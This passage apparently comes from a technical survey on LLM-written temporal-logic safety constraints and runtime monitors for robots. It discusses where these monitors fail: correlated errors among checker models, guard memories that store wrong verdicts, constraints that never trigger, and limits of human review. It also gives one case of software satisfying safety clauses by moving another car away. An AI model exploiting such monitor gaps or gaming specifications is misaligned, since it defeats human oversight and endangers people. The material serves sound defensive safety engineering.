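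In the table, switching to another model family prevents about a quarter of the shared errors. The measured benefit was smaller. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a different classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For individual pairs of models, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Using a checker from another company therefore doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors, and the checker's accuracy matters at least as much as which company made it.

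Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about as much as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that some open-ended maths and coding problems defeated all 67 models in its test, and that correlations between pairs of models understate how often this happens.

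Changing the prompt is an even weaker way to get an independent check. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined five programs at a time by majority vote. Mixing models gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% for a single model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

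Sometimes the shared mistake comes from the instruction. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The paper traces many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

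Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same fault form a majority. Similarly, several models writing constraints could outvote a mistake that only one of them makes, but not a misreading that most of them share.

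### Checks that need no written constraint

Some checks don't require a correct constraint. One is to ask a model opposite questions, such as whether red should be above green and whether green should be above red. Two yeses reveal an error even if nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their text answers, depending on the dataset and after correcting for a tendency to say yes. In most of the remaining cases, at least one model got both answers backwards without contradicting itself. A planner that has the tower upside down would also get both answers backwards, so this check would probably miss the error.

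Another approach is to compare the present with past normal runs. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, had a language model convert a description of each normal scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. While the robot works, the system embeds the current scene and looks for the closest match:

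anomaly score = −(highest cosine similarity to any stored scene)

Each normal scene is scored against all the others, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of those scores. If 95% of normal scenes have a closest match with a similarity of at least 0.93, a scene whose closest match is 0.90 counts as an anomaly. By design, about 5% of normal scenes are also flagged, so a robot that stopped at every flag would get little done.

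A slower language model therefore decides whether the anomaly matters. In one test, a keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land. While the model decides, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback, such as another landing site. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the model chose. A drone that planned its escape only after detecting a danger succeeded in 15% of them.

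Given correct lists of the objects in view in a driving simulator, a small embedding model detected 69% of anomalies and a larger one detected 95%. Both flagged 5% of normal scenes. On the drone's computer, the small model took 0.03 seconds per scene and the larger one took 0.32. GPT-4, when asked directly, detected 74% of anomalies and flagged 19% of normal scenes. All these models are old, but the comparison shows that examples of normal operation can make up for a weaker model.

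This method can detect a hazard that nobody wrote a constraint for. It probably wouldn't detect the upside-down tower, because a neat stack of three blocks looks normal if the robot has built stacks in various orders before. The system will also treat any mistakes in past runs as normal.

### Mistakes that stay in RoboSafe's memory

The guard in *RoboSafe* has a related weakness. It uses remembered cases as examples when it writes tests for an action, and it can add its own cases to that memory. The only condition is that their predicates are "error-free" and run successfully. *RoboSafe* states that most generated predicates are already correct, but it describes no test of whether the verdict was right.

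Many wrong predicates run without errors. Suppose the guard checks for a fork in the robot's hand when it should check inside the microwave. The code returns false, the microwave starts with a fork in it, and the case enters the memory, presumably as a benign one. The next day, a spoon is in the microwave. The stored case matches the action exactly and the scene closely, so it will probably be among the three examples the guard retrieves, and the guard may copy the faulty test. Without the memory, the guard would have written a new test, which might have been correct.

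If 2% of the stored cases were wrong and the guard picked three at random, about 6% of its prompts would contain a wrong example:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

But the guard picks similar cases, so the bad examples would turn up mostly in the tasks where they can do harm. The paper's ablations vary the guard model and a retrieval setting but not the memory's contents, so the size of the effect is unknown. A stricter rule would store a case only after someone confirmed the verdict. Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong isn't enough to confirm it, since a stove left on by mistake usually doesn't start a fire.

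## Testing a constraint before it is enforced

A wrong constraint does no harm if somebody finds it before a robot relies on it. Software can run several tests on the formula alone. Other tests need working sensors, recorded runs or a person's time, but they find errors that tests of the formula alone cannot.

### Grammar and types

The cheapest test is whether the formula follows the grammar of its language. *LTLGuard* describes a system for small models on a local computer that enforces the grammar while the model writes. It can also add similar requirements, already translated, to the prompt as examples. Each cell of the table gives the share of formulas that were well-formed, followed by the share that were correct, for 70 requirements:

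| Model | No aids | Grammar enforced | Grammar enforced, similar examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% / 68.5% | 97.1% / 50.0% | 95.7% / 75.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4% / 31.4% | 85.7% / 27.1% | 92.8% / 67.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini-4B | 47.1% / 24.2% | 55.7% / 15.7% | 90.0% / 60.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% / 7.1% | 15.7% / 5.7% | 87.1% / 38.5% |

With the grammar enforced, all four models wrote more well-formed formulas but fewer correct ones. Correctness probably fell partly because the prompt also contained the grammar. Adding the grammar to the prompt, without enforcing it, lowered both scores for every model. The examples raised correctness, but they can make a system look better than it is. On a harder set of 36 requirements, the best version with Qwen2.5-14B got 75.0% right, but 15 of the 36 had the same structure as a stored example. Without the overlapping examples, it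 got 50.0% right.

A type checker goes further than a grammar by testing whether the parts of a formula fit together. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving software. The descriptions use signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to LTL. Each clause names the one role whose movements it may change, such as the attacking car or the car under test, and lists the other vehicles it may read. Ordinary code then checks the descriptions against five rules. The rejected drafts in the last column are illustrative.

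| Rule | What it requires | A draft it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | Known predicates, and times within the scenario | A condition for second 8 of a five-second scenario |
| Ownership | Each clause changes only its own role and lists every other one it reads | A clause that mentions the attacking car without listing it |
| Causality | The tested car responds to the attack only once it is observable | The tested car keeps clear of the attacker from the first moment |
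| Non-vacuity | There is an attack, and it isn't already happening in the original scene | "The car ahead is braking", when it already was |
| Physical consistency | Speeds and accelerations are within the vehicle's limits | A car that brakes at 30 m/s² |

When Zeng and colleagues dropped the ownership rule and let each clause move both cars, the software satisfied the tested car's safety clauses by moving the attacker out of the way, and the rate of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%. A household rule that a robot and a person stay a metre apart also needs an owner, because the robot should be the one to keep its distance.

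Six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 698 first drafts. The checker rejected 111 of them, including 61 that could not have run. For each rejected draft, it returned an error naming the clause and the broken rule, and the model had up to three rounds to repair the draft. The 111 drafts produced 3 valid scenarios when run without the check and 15 after checking and repair. Most of the repaired drafts still failed to produce a valid scenario, as did most drafts that passed the check at the first attempt. In total, the 698 drafts produced 152 valid scenarios.

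### Predicates that no sensor reports

A type checker can confirm that a predicate is in the robot's vocabulary, but not that the robot's sensors can detect it. In the earlier tea example, tea_flowing was in the vocabulary, but the camera model never reported it, so the constraint containing it never triggered.

To find this error, someone has to pour tea in front of the camera and then stop. The predicate should become true when the pouring starts and false when it stops. The test has to cover both, because a predicate that is always false passes every test in which nobody pours tea.

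A few successful trials also prove little about how often the predicate is right. One that is wrong a tenth of the time would still get through 30 independent trials without an error about 4% of the time:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

Thirty trials without an error therefore support an error rate below about 10%, and about 300 are needed to support one below 1%. The earlier calculation for a 30-second walk allowed only one false alarm in about 2,900 checks. No one will stage enough trials to confirm a rate that low, so rare errors have to be found in recordings of ordinary work.

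### Rules that cannot all hold

The next test takes the whole specification and looks for at least one trace that satisfies every formula in it. *LTLGuard* uses an existing solver for this and tries it on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Together they become:

□ (request → ◇ granted) ∧ □ ¬granted ∧ ◇ request

No trace satisfies this formula, and the solver returns the parts that conflict. Without the third requirement, a system that never receives a request would satisfy the other two, and the solver would find no conflict.

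Robot rules can hide a conflict in the same way. "Stop when the alarm sounds" and "never stop on the stairs" are consistent as long as the alarm never sounds while the robot is on the stairs. To expose the problem, a tester has to add that situation:

□ (alarm → stopped) ∧ □ (on_stairs → ¬stopped) ∧ ◇ (alarm ∧ on_stairs)

The test can also reveal translation errors. When the second requirement read "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as □ ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. This contradicted the third requirement, so the solver still reported a conflict, and its list of conflicting parts pointed to the faulty formula. When the second requirement read "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated all three sentences correctly but joined them with "or". This removed the conflict, because only one of the three then had to hold. RoboGuard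 prevents this mistake by using ordinary code to join the formulas.

The system can send a conflict back to the model for repair. But the model can remove the conflict by weakening the correct rule, so the repaired specification needs testing again.

A solver doesn't take the meaning of predicates into account. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of "speed above 100" and "speed above 80". The first implies the second, but a solver that treats them as unrelated symbols will consider traces in which only the first is true. Dokhanchi et al. avoid this by splitting such predicates into ranges that don't overlap. Similarly, a solver would accept a trace in which the robot is holding a box and its hands are empty, unless somebody adds a rule that excludes it.

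Rules can also be consistent with each other but impossible to satisfy in a particular place, so finding such errors requires the map as well as the formulas. In 408 of 543 failed driving attempts, the clauses that the software could not satisfy included one about the road. Zeng and colleagues report that the attacking car typically had to turn or cross at a junction while staying within the tested car's road corridor from the start. All these drafts had passed the five type rules.

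### Constraints that never fail or never trigger

Some formulas are true whatever happens, so a monitor that uses one never raises an alarm. People with training in logic write them too. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked users to formalise the requirement that, at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One user with a background in formal logic wrote:

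◇[0,30] (speed > 100 → □[0,20] speed > 100)

The numbers in brackets are time limits in seconds. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true at that moment. If the speed stays above 100 throughout, it stays above 100 for the first 20 seconds, so the implication is true at the start. The formula is therefore always true, even for a parked car. Replacing the arrow with "and" fixes it.

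A solver can identify a formula that can never fail by checking that no trace satisfies its negation. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* runs this check and also tests whether any trace satisfies the formula itself, but a formula can pass both tests and still have the wrong meaning.

The same kind of software can examine parts of a formula. *MightyPPL* (2025) lists three faults to look for: a part that is always true or never true, a part that the other conditions already imply, and a part that could be replaced by "false" without making any difference. Redundancy does not directly harm a robot, but it often means the writer misunderstood something.

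A constraint that can fail but never triggers in practice is a more common problem. The constraint □ (pouring → cup_under_spout) holds in every run where the robot doesn't pour, so those runs don't show whether the cup condition works. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic detection of it to 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now test for it as standard, while the hand-written checks around AI agents have no equivalent test.

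Under the criterion in *LASA* (2025), a run tests part of a formula if replacing that part with "true" and then with "false" gives different verdicts. For a rule that the robot may pour only into a cup, a run without pouring passes both □ (pouring → true) and □ (pouring → false), so it does not test the cup condition. A run in which the robot pours into a cup passes the first version but fails the second, so it does test the condition.

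A constraint can pass a run vacuously, because the condition that triggers it never occurs. Counting these cases over many runs is more informative than checking one run. If a constraint on pouring passes 100 runs but only two involve pouring, it has in effect been tested twice. If the version with tea_flowing never triggers in 100 runs that include 40 pours, something is wrong with the predicate. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) develops a measure of vacuity for a trained controller as a whole.

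A related check finds constraints that are too strict. It adds ◇ pouring to the formula, which requires the robot to pour at some time, and tests whether the result can still be satisfied. The correct constraint passes, but "never pour" fails because it contradicts the added requirement.

### Replaying recorded runs

The formula ◇ cup_under_spout requires only that the cup be under the spout at some time. It would pass all the tests on the formula alone, because it is well-formed, its predicate is observable, and it can be satisfied and violated. To find out that it is the wrong constraint, a tester has to compare the monitor's verdicts with runs that people have labelled as good or bad.

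Testing a constraint requires both good and bad runs, as the driving study shows. Zeng and colleagues compared their monitor's results on 400 attempts to generate a scenario with those of judging programs that shared no code with it. People wrote the specifications for this test. A "good" run here is one that produces a usable test scenario, not one with safe driving.

| | Judges accepted | Judges rejected |
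|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepted | 203 | 1 |
| Monitor rejected | 81 | 115 |

The monitor rejected 115 of the 116 bad runs (99% recall), but only 115 of its 196 rejections were of bad runs (59% precision). A test with only bad runs would have shown the high recall but none of the 81 false alarms.

The judges used the same definition of a good scenario as the specification, so their agreement can't show whether that definition is wrong. Replay is further limited on robots because people try to avoid accidents, which leaves few bad runs to replay. It also doesn't test the intervention, because a recording can't show what the robot would have done after the alarm.

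### Small changes to the constraint

A constraint may give the right verdict on every recording simply because the recordings are too easy. To find out, a tester can change the constraint slightly and see whether any verdict changes. Take the four short traces from the earlier tea example, in which the robot pours into a cup, pours with no cup there, loses the cup during the pour, or never pours. Three changed versions of □ (pouring → cup_under_spout) compare with it as follows:

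| Changed version | Traces with a different verdict |
|---|---|
| □ (cup_under_spout → pouring) | Pours into the cup; pours with no cup |
| ◇ (pouring → cup_under_spout) | Pours with no cup; cup taken away |
| □ (pouring → ◇ cup_under_spout) | None |

The third version allows the robot to pour first as long as a cup arrives later. The four traces can't distinguish it from the original, so passing them is no evidence for one over the other. The missing trace is:

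{} → {pouring} → {cup}

Here the robot starts pouring, and somebody then pushes a cup under the spout. The original constraint raises an alarm and the changed version does not. The same method works for numerical tolerances. Tolerances of 15 and 20 degrees would both accept a pan tilted by 5 degrees and reject one tilted by 40, so recordings of only those two tilts cannot show which tolerance is right.

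Software can find a trace that distinguishes two formulas. The procedure in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) first goes through all short traces, from shortest to longest, until it finds one that satisfies one formula but not the other. If there is none, it can build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy only one of the formulas. If the automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent. If either step finds a trace, a person only has to decide whether that run is acceptable.

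Saha and colleagues use the same idea to compare formulas that different models wrote for one sentence, and a language model judges which verdict fits the text. Disagreement between the formulas is a useful sign that a sentence is difficult. Formulas from four models had the same meaning for 86.7% of short robot instructions but only 25.0% of Virginia's driving laws. But if all the models misread a sentence in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the error.

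Programmers have long made deliberate changes to the program instead of its specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) introduced 40 types of fault into programs that software can prove correct. If a faulty program still meets its specification, the specification may be too weak. A manual review of some of the undetected faults in 794 programs found five weak specifications. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses altered programs to test specifications that language models wrote, and *SpecRL* (2026) scores a specification by the share of deliberately wrong outputs it rejects.

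The equivalent test for a robot alters the trace of a good run, for example by removing the cup for one moment during a pour, and checks that the monitor raises an alarm. But the programs in *SpecRL* have exactly one right output for each input, so any change makes the output wrong. A robot can do most tasks in many acceptable ways, so someone has to confirm that the altered run is bad.

### Building a formula one symbol at a time

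All of these tests examine a finished formula. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, instead measure how uncertain the model is while it writes. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's rough confidence into a set of candidates with a known chance of including the right one. The system adds one operator or predicate at a time:

1. It asks GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol, giving it the instruction and the formula so far.
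2. It discards malformed answers, merges answers that are close in meaning, and calculates how often each remaining answer occurred.
3. It keeps every answer whose frequency reaches a threshold.
4. If only one answer is left, it adds that symbol. If there are several, DeepSeek-V3 goes through the same procedure, and only answers that both models kept remain.
5. If there are still several, a person chooses. If the right answer is missing, the person stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

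In the paper's example, the instruction is "pick up the red box and place it in storage", and the next symbol should be about the box. To keep the example short, the system asks only five times. Two answers name the red box, one a red package and one a green bottle, and one is malformed. Without the malformed answer, the frequencies are 50%, 25% and 25%. The system treats "package" as another word for "box", which gives 75% for the red box and 25% for the bottle. Only the red box remains with a threshold of 30%, but both remain with a threshold of 20%, and the system then asks the second model.

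Merging is sensible here, but it would hide a real ambiguity in a room that contained both a red box and a red package.

### The threshold for 100 calibration cases

The threshold comes from calibration cases, which are instructions with known correct formulas. For each case, the researchers find the step at which either model produced the correct symbol least often:

score = 1 − lowest frequency of the correct symbol

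If the correct symbol never fell below 60% in either model, the score is 0.4. If one of the models never produced it at some step, the score is 1.

The scores are then sorted from smallest to largest. For n cases and a target of 1 − α, the method takes the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 cases and a target of 95%:

⌈101 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈95.95⌉ = 96

So it takes the 96th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 30%.

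The threshold is the 96th calibration score rather than the 95th because the new instruction also has a score, which is unknown. If the instruction comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 101 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 96th calibration score is at least 96/101, or 95.05%. The 95th would guarantee only 94.06%. Because the score is taken from the worst step, one threshold covers every symbol in the formula.

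This leads to the guarantee:

P(the formula means the same as the instruction) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee assumes that the person picks the right answer whenever it is among the candidates. The two models' errors do not have to be independent, because the calibration scores already reflect how the models behave together on real instructions. This is a considerable advantage over asking a second model and hoping it makes different mistakes.

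Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the method on delivery tasks, with 200 calibration cases and 20 new instructions in each of ten rounds. At a target of 99%, 99.24% of translations were correct, and the system referred 0.378% of the symbols to a person. About 4% of the formulas needed a person's help at least once, compared with 36.5% without the second model. The 99.24% success rate corresponds to only one or two errors in about 200 test translations, too few to make the decimals meaningful. But it is a large improvement over the 87.4% achieved in a similar test by always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer.

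Most of the remaining mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote:

◇ (monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ □ monument_3

The second part requires the robot to be at the monument from the start, so a monitor would raise an alarm before the robot set off. Replaying one good run would have revealed this error.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only if new instructions resemble the calibration cases. The researchers also kept the old calibration and tried instructions about sending messages, answering people's questions and exploring. At the same 99% target, only 84.5% of translations were correct. The system asked a person about 6% of these formulas, barely more than before, so the drop in accuracy was hard to detect from the number of questions.

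The resemblance has to include how people interpret a sentence. One test instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" delivering a pass. The "while" could mean that the robot may start the delivery before it reaches street 4, or that it delivers afterwards. The researchers chose the first reading and counted the second as an error. A user who means the second gets a formula for the first, which the method certifies as correct.

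Even with agreement about the sentence, the formula may permit things that nobody wants. The correct translation of the red box instruction in the paper is:

◇ (pick_up_red_box ∧ ◇ (in_storage ∧ put_down))

A robot that picks up the red box, drops it in the corridor and then puts a bottle down in storage satisfies this formula, because put_down doesn't specify which object. The robot could also put the box down hard enough to break what is inside and still satisfy the formula. The guarantee covers fidelity to the instruction, as judged by a reference formula, but not wishes that the instruction leaves unstated.

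*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calibration to finished formulas, which its system either accepts or withholds. Without calibration, agreement among repeated answers can be misleading. When five translations by GPT-5.2 into signal temporal logic all agreed, they were still wrong 37.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also had a model translate each formula back into English and compared the result with the instruction.

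With a risk limit of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the formulas in signal temporal logic and none in LTL. The limit applies to wrong accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, including those whose formulas the system withheld. If the system reached that limit in signal temporal logic, about 29% (10/34.7) of the accepted formulas would be wrong. The test data also contained 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, and a score based only on the instruction and the formula can't resolve those conflicts.

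A specification usually contains several rules, and one wrong rule may be enough to cause harm. If each of 40 independent rules has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are is:

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

If errors tend to occur together, the chance that all 40 rules are right changes, but it cannot fall below 60%. For that chance to reach 95% with independent errors, each rule would need to be right about 99.87% of the time. Conformal prediction can certify that rate only with at least 780 calibration cases, and with exactly 780, the threshold depends on the largest score. If either model failed to produce a correct symbol in even one of those cases, the largest score is 1, and the candidate set must include every possible symbol.

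## What people can oversee through generated constraints

A monitor built from written constraints gives people more to inspect than a model that only judges whether an action looks safe. Suppose a robot stops while pouring tea. If a model gave the action a safety score of 0.3, there is little to examine besides the score. If a constraint failed, the log can contain a line like this:

```
14:02:07  rule 12, version 3  pouring=true  cup_under_spout=false  stop
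```

A person can then look up who approved version 3, compare it with version 2, check the camera image for the cup, and correct the rule without retraining a model. This helps only if people can tell when a constraint is wrong, and the monitor's log has no entries for hazards that its constraints leave out.

### Reviewing specifications made from food-safety law

In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had people review specifications that language models had written from Canadian food-safety rules. Gherkin is a structured form of English used in software testing. A robot rule in Gherkin might read "Given the robot is holding a cup, when it walks, then the cup stays upright".

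Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 30 specifications. Ten students who knew the format each rated 12, so every specification had two reviewers. The students rated the specifications mostly or fully complete in 94% of the 120 assessments, and mostly or fully clear in all of them.

The written comments were more critical, with 64 of 105 pointing out possible problems. Reviewers mentioned omissions 25 times and off-topic or invented content 16 times. One law requires the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, before the name of a Canadian company on certain foreign foods. The generated specification required the company's name and address but left out those words, which were the point of the rule. Another law requires the quantity of a liquid to be determined as if the liquid were at 20 °C. The specification made the system display a warning and refuse to measure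 at any other temperature, and both reviewers objected to the invented warning.

Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because software can pass all its tests and still break the law. They think reviewers notice invented content more easily because reviewers expect it from language models. The study did not measure either point. It also had no reference specifications, so nobody knows how many omissions both reviewers missed.

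The reasoning is plausible, though. A reviewer can see an invented warning in the specification, but has to go back to the law to find a missing phrase. Someone reviewing a robot's constraints should therefore start from a list of hazards and look for the constraint that covers each one. A reviewer who starts from the constraints can easily miss a hazard that none of them covers.

### Can people tell what a formula permits?

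Temporal logic is harder to review than Gherkin. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person judged 30 specifications for a grid game in which a team must fetch a flag while avoiding its opponents. For each specification, they had to say whether every plan it permitted would win, whether it permitted a losing plan, or whether it permitted no plan at all.

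They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were mostly right about the valid ones and mostly wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The same habit would lead people to approve weak constraints for a runtime monitor. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred specifications presented as indented English text, but this format did not improve their accuracy.

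*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. Some had to draw three winning paths before approving a specification, or one losing path before rejecting it. They were right 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 62% for those who drew nothing. Drawing roughly doubled the time they took, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

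Three winning paths are weak evidence because the specification may also permit a fourth path that loses. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers such edge cases automatically. For the tea rule, it could show the run in which the robot starts pouring before the cup arrives.

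These results may overstate the difficulty for short household rules. The specifications in the second study had 43 to 97 symbols, whereas "pour only when the cup is under the spout" has very few. But neither study found that complexity significantly affected accuracy.

People make mistakes with even short formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist introducing LTL in a talk made a mistake that nobody else in the audience noticed. They later tested 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The researchers got 15% wrong when translating formulas into English and 28% wrong when translating English into formulas. Students got 23% to 24% wrong on the first task and 47% wrong on the second. Both groups found reading formulas easier than writing them, which supports having a person check generated formulas, as the Safety Chip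 does, although a 15% error rate is high for a final check.

Careful review can find errors that a proof cannot. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 formal software specifications by one of its authors, who compared each part with the original description. An error counted only if the reviewer produced a test case that exposed it and a corrected version. The review found errors in 21 specifications. Some of these specifications had already passed a proof, because the proof showed only that two versions of a condition agreed, and both were wrong in the same way. The reviewer had to know the specification language and the intended behaviour. Nobody measured how many errors the review missed.

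### Turning a formula back into English

A person who can't read LTL can still check an English description of a formula. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, describe a system that works this way with signal temporal logic. In one example, a user asks for a blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model writes:

◇[0,300] blind_closed

The system translates this back as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user sees the mistake and explains that the blind must stay closed throughout, and the model changes ◇ to □.

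This process raised Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy from 88.6% to 99.2% on 500 requirements, with a language model playing the user. In a separate comparison, telling the model only that its formula was wrong gave about 90% accuracy, so most of the improvement came from explaining the error. Experts examined 634 accepted formulas and found five wrong.

Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, but Ye and Yin point out that acceptance doesn't prove the formula matches what the user wants. Acceptance requires a model that can act on corrections. In one failed session, a small model repaired the first of four requirements and then repeated the same incomplete formula until the tenth and final round.

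These results look much better than those for the flag game, probably because the task is easier. Ye and Yin's users compared a description with what they had asked for, while the flag game's players had to work out everything a specification would allow. A request can still be unsafe even if the description matches it.

A back-translation can also hide an error. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Many people would take this to mean that the motor then stops, but the formula motor_on U at_destination allows it to keep running. A word-for-word back-translation repeats "until", so the user accepts it without noticing the difference. A better description would add that the motor may stay on after the robot arrives.

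Errors in grounding are harder to spot. The constraint □ (tea_flowing → cup_under_spout) translates to "whenever tea is flowing, the cup is under the spout", which sounds right even if the robot's camera model never detects flowing tea. In SCP-NL2TL, Wang and colleagues score formulas using back-translations that contain placeholders, such as "if prop_1 holds, then prop_2 must hold". These back-translations can expose a wrong time limit but not a predicate about the wrong object.

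The translator should therefore receive only the formula, since a model that also sees the request may repeat it instead of describing the formula. LIMP avoids this problem by translating with a fixed program. Newcomb and Ochoa also suggest short explanations that link each part of the requirement to part of the formula, as well as timeline pictures. A timeline could show the motor still running after the robot arrives.

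### When a robot writes constraints all day

People can review a standing rule before the robot starts, but they can't review every test that a guard such as RoboSafe's writes just before an action. If a robot acts every 20 seconds for eight hours a day and the guard writes three tests for each action, that makes 4,320 tests a day. At 30 seconds per test, a person would need 36 hours to read them.

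A random sample of 60 would take half an hour. If 2% of the predicates were wrong, the chance that the sample contained at least one would be:

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

If the reviewer recognised only half of the wrong predicates, the chance of finding one would fall to 45% on a given day but reach 95% over five days. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out that the generator has become unreliable. It cannot protect anyone from a particular wrong predicate, because the robot has already acted by the time the reviewer sees it. The sample also has to include actions that raised no alarm, since these include the violations that the checks missed.

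Before the robot starts, people can review the safety rules, the prompt and examples given to the model, and the results of a fixed set of tests. A new model or prompt can change every future constraint, so it needs the same tests even if nobody has edited a rule.

### A separate layer with authority over the robot

Qin and colleagues propose keeping the authority to act outside the planner. The planner may only propose a skill. Each skill comes with a description of its preconditions, permissions, risk level and options for recovery. A separate governance layer then handles the request in several stages:

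1. *Admission* checks whether the skill is registered and permitted in this environment.
2. *Policy* checks the details of the request. It can allow, modify or deny the action, or refer it to a person.
3. *A watcher* follows the execution and raises an alarm if something goes wrong.
4. *Recovery* retries, returns the robot to an earlier safe state, or stops it.
5. *Human override* lets people approve actions beforehand, interrupt them or take control, depending on the setting.

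A log records the decisions at each stage. In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch an object in a room it shares with people. The policy allows the grasp but lowers its force and speed. When a person comes close, the watcher pauses the robot and a human supervisor takes over the decision. The robot resumes once the area is clear. In simulation, the policy could be looser without any change to the planner.

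Qin and colleagues prove that no action can reach the robot without passing the admission and policy checks, because the design provides no other route. They assume that the rules contain no contradictions and cover every registered skill and environment. This assumption is the most doubtful part of the proof when the constraints are generated. Although a solver can look for contradictions, it can't list hazards that everyone overlooked.

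Their simulation also gives little evidence about how well a watcher would work, because the watcher's detection rate of 61.3% mostly reflects an assumption. The researchers set its chance of detecting a violation to 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment, for an average of 60%. The design makes clear who decides what, but the experiment doesn't show that a real camera would notice the person in time.

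### A distance rule derived from a safety standard

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, use a language model only during design. It reads ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, and helps engineers derive a condition for robots that work near people:

d ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

Here d is the distance to the person, v_max is the highest speed at which the person and the robot can approach each other, T_stop is the time the system takes to detect the person and decide, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. Ordinary software evaluates the condition at runtime. Two small computers run this software independently, so one can continue if the other fails. In tests, T_stop was at most 58 milliseconds.

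The condition looks cautious, but a worked example reveals a gap. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, which takes 15 centimetres. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The condition then requires:

2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.15 ≈ 0.38 metres

But the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. Together they cover 15 centimetres before braking begins and up to 63 centimetres during braking, or 78 in total. With a gap of 38 centimetres, they would meet while the robot was still moving at about 0.7 m/s. The formula multiplies the approach speed by the decision time but not by the braking time. An engineer could fix this with a larger margin, but only after noticing the problem. As in the flag game, the error is easier to see in an example than in the formula.

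The researchers aim for Category 3 and Performance Level d, two ratings from ISO 13849-1, but do not claim certification. Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the safety function. The performance level rates how reliably the control system carries out that function. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, made this combination its default. Reliable hardware doesn't ensure that the distance in the formula is correct. Similarly, SafeGate takes hazards from ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, but this doesn't by itself make a robot comply with the standard.

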